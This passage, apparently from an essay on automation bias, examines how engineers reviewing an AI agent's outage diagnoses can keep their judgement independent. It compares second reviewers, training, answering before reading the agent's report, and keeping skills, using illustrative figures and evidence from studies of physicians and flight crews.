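| Some errors harder than others | 400 | 250 | 150 |
| Both have read the agent's reasoning | 400 | 360 | 40 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how the same review can be six times as useful when the reviewer works independently. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 diagnoses, 180 of them wrong, and the first engineer accepts all the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The second engineer then has 892 diagnoses to review. At ten minutes each, an independent reviewer spends about 3.4 hours for every error caught, and one who has absorbed the agent's reasoning spends about 21. Independent review might be worthwhile for any change that could cause a serious outage, but review by someone who has absorbed the agent's reasoning would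 be hard to justify for most changes, particularly at companies where the number of changes is already growing faster than the number of reviewers.

Loss of skill would weaken a pair of reviewers more than a single one. If working with the agent raised each engineer's miss rate from 40% to 50%, one engineer would miss a quarter more errors. Two engineers working independently would together miss 25% of errors instead of 16%, an increase of more than half.

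Some evidence suggests that a second person can add little when both people see the same advice. *Check the box!* reports that two-person crews in a flight simulation were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. The experiment didn't measure how often both crew members missed the same error, but sharing a display and talking to each other would tend to make this more common.

A second AI that uses a different model and gets only the original evidence could be more independent than a colleague who has read the first AI's answer. The traffic light in the follow-up trial worked somewhat like this, since other models judged ChatGPT's recommendations. But models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes, and two agents that search the same outdated wiki could easily agree on a wrong answer.

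### An engineer about to act on a diagnosis

Suppose an agent reports that a full database is causing an outage and recommends deleting old records. The table shows how a team could apply each remedy.

| Remedy | What the team would do | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Practise on replayed incidents, some with wrong diagnoses, and discuss what gave the errors away | Trained physicians, with no untrained group for comparison |
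| Accountability | Show a reminder when the engineer's diagnosis differs from the agent's | One small online trial with physicians |
| Answering first | Have the engineer write down a likely cause before opening the agent's report | A randomised trial with physicians, without planted errors |
| Keeping skills | Have engineers handle some minor incidents without the agent | Proposals from doctors, not a trial |
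| Second reviewer | Give a colleague the symptoms, the logs and the proposed command, but not the agent's explanation | Flight crews and double reading in radiology |

None of the experiments described here tested these remedies on engineers acting on an agent's diagnosis. The participants most like engineers were the developers in Shen and Tamkin's trial, but they were learning a library, not deciding whether to trust a recommendation.

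Answering first is probably the easiest to try. It need not delay the response to an outage if the engineer writes down a suspected cause while the agent is still investigating. The six engineers whom Senja and colleagues interviewed used the agent's diagnosis to form their first hypothesis, so this would change how they work. An engineer who suspected a failed disk would have a reason to check it before deleting any records. An engineer with no suspected cause could write that down and ask for a second reviewer before doing anything irreversible.

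The team would also have a record of the engineer's first answer, the agent's diagnosis and the eventual cause. After enough incidents, it could calculate how often engineers gave up a right answer for a wrong one, and how often they ignored an agent that was right. If it asked for a first answer in only a random half of minor incidents, it could compare how long the two halves took to resolve.
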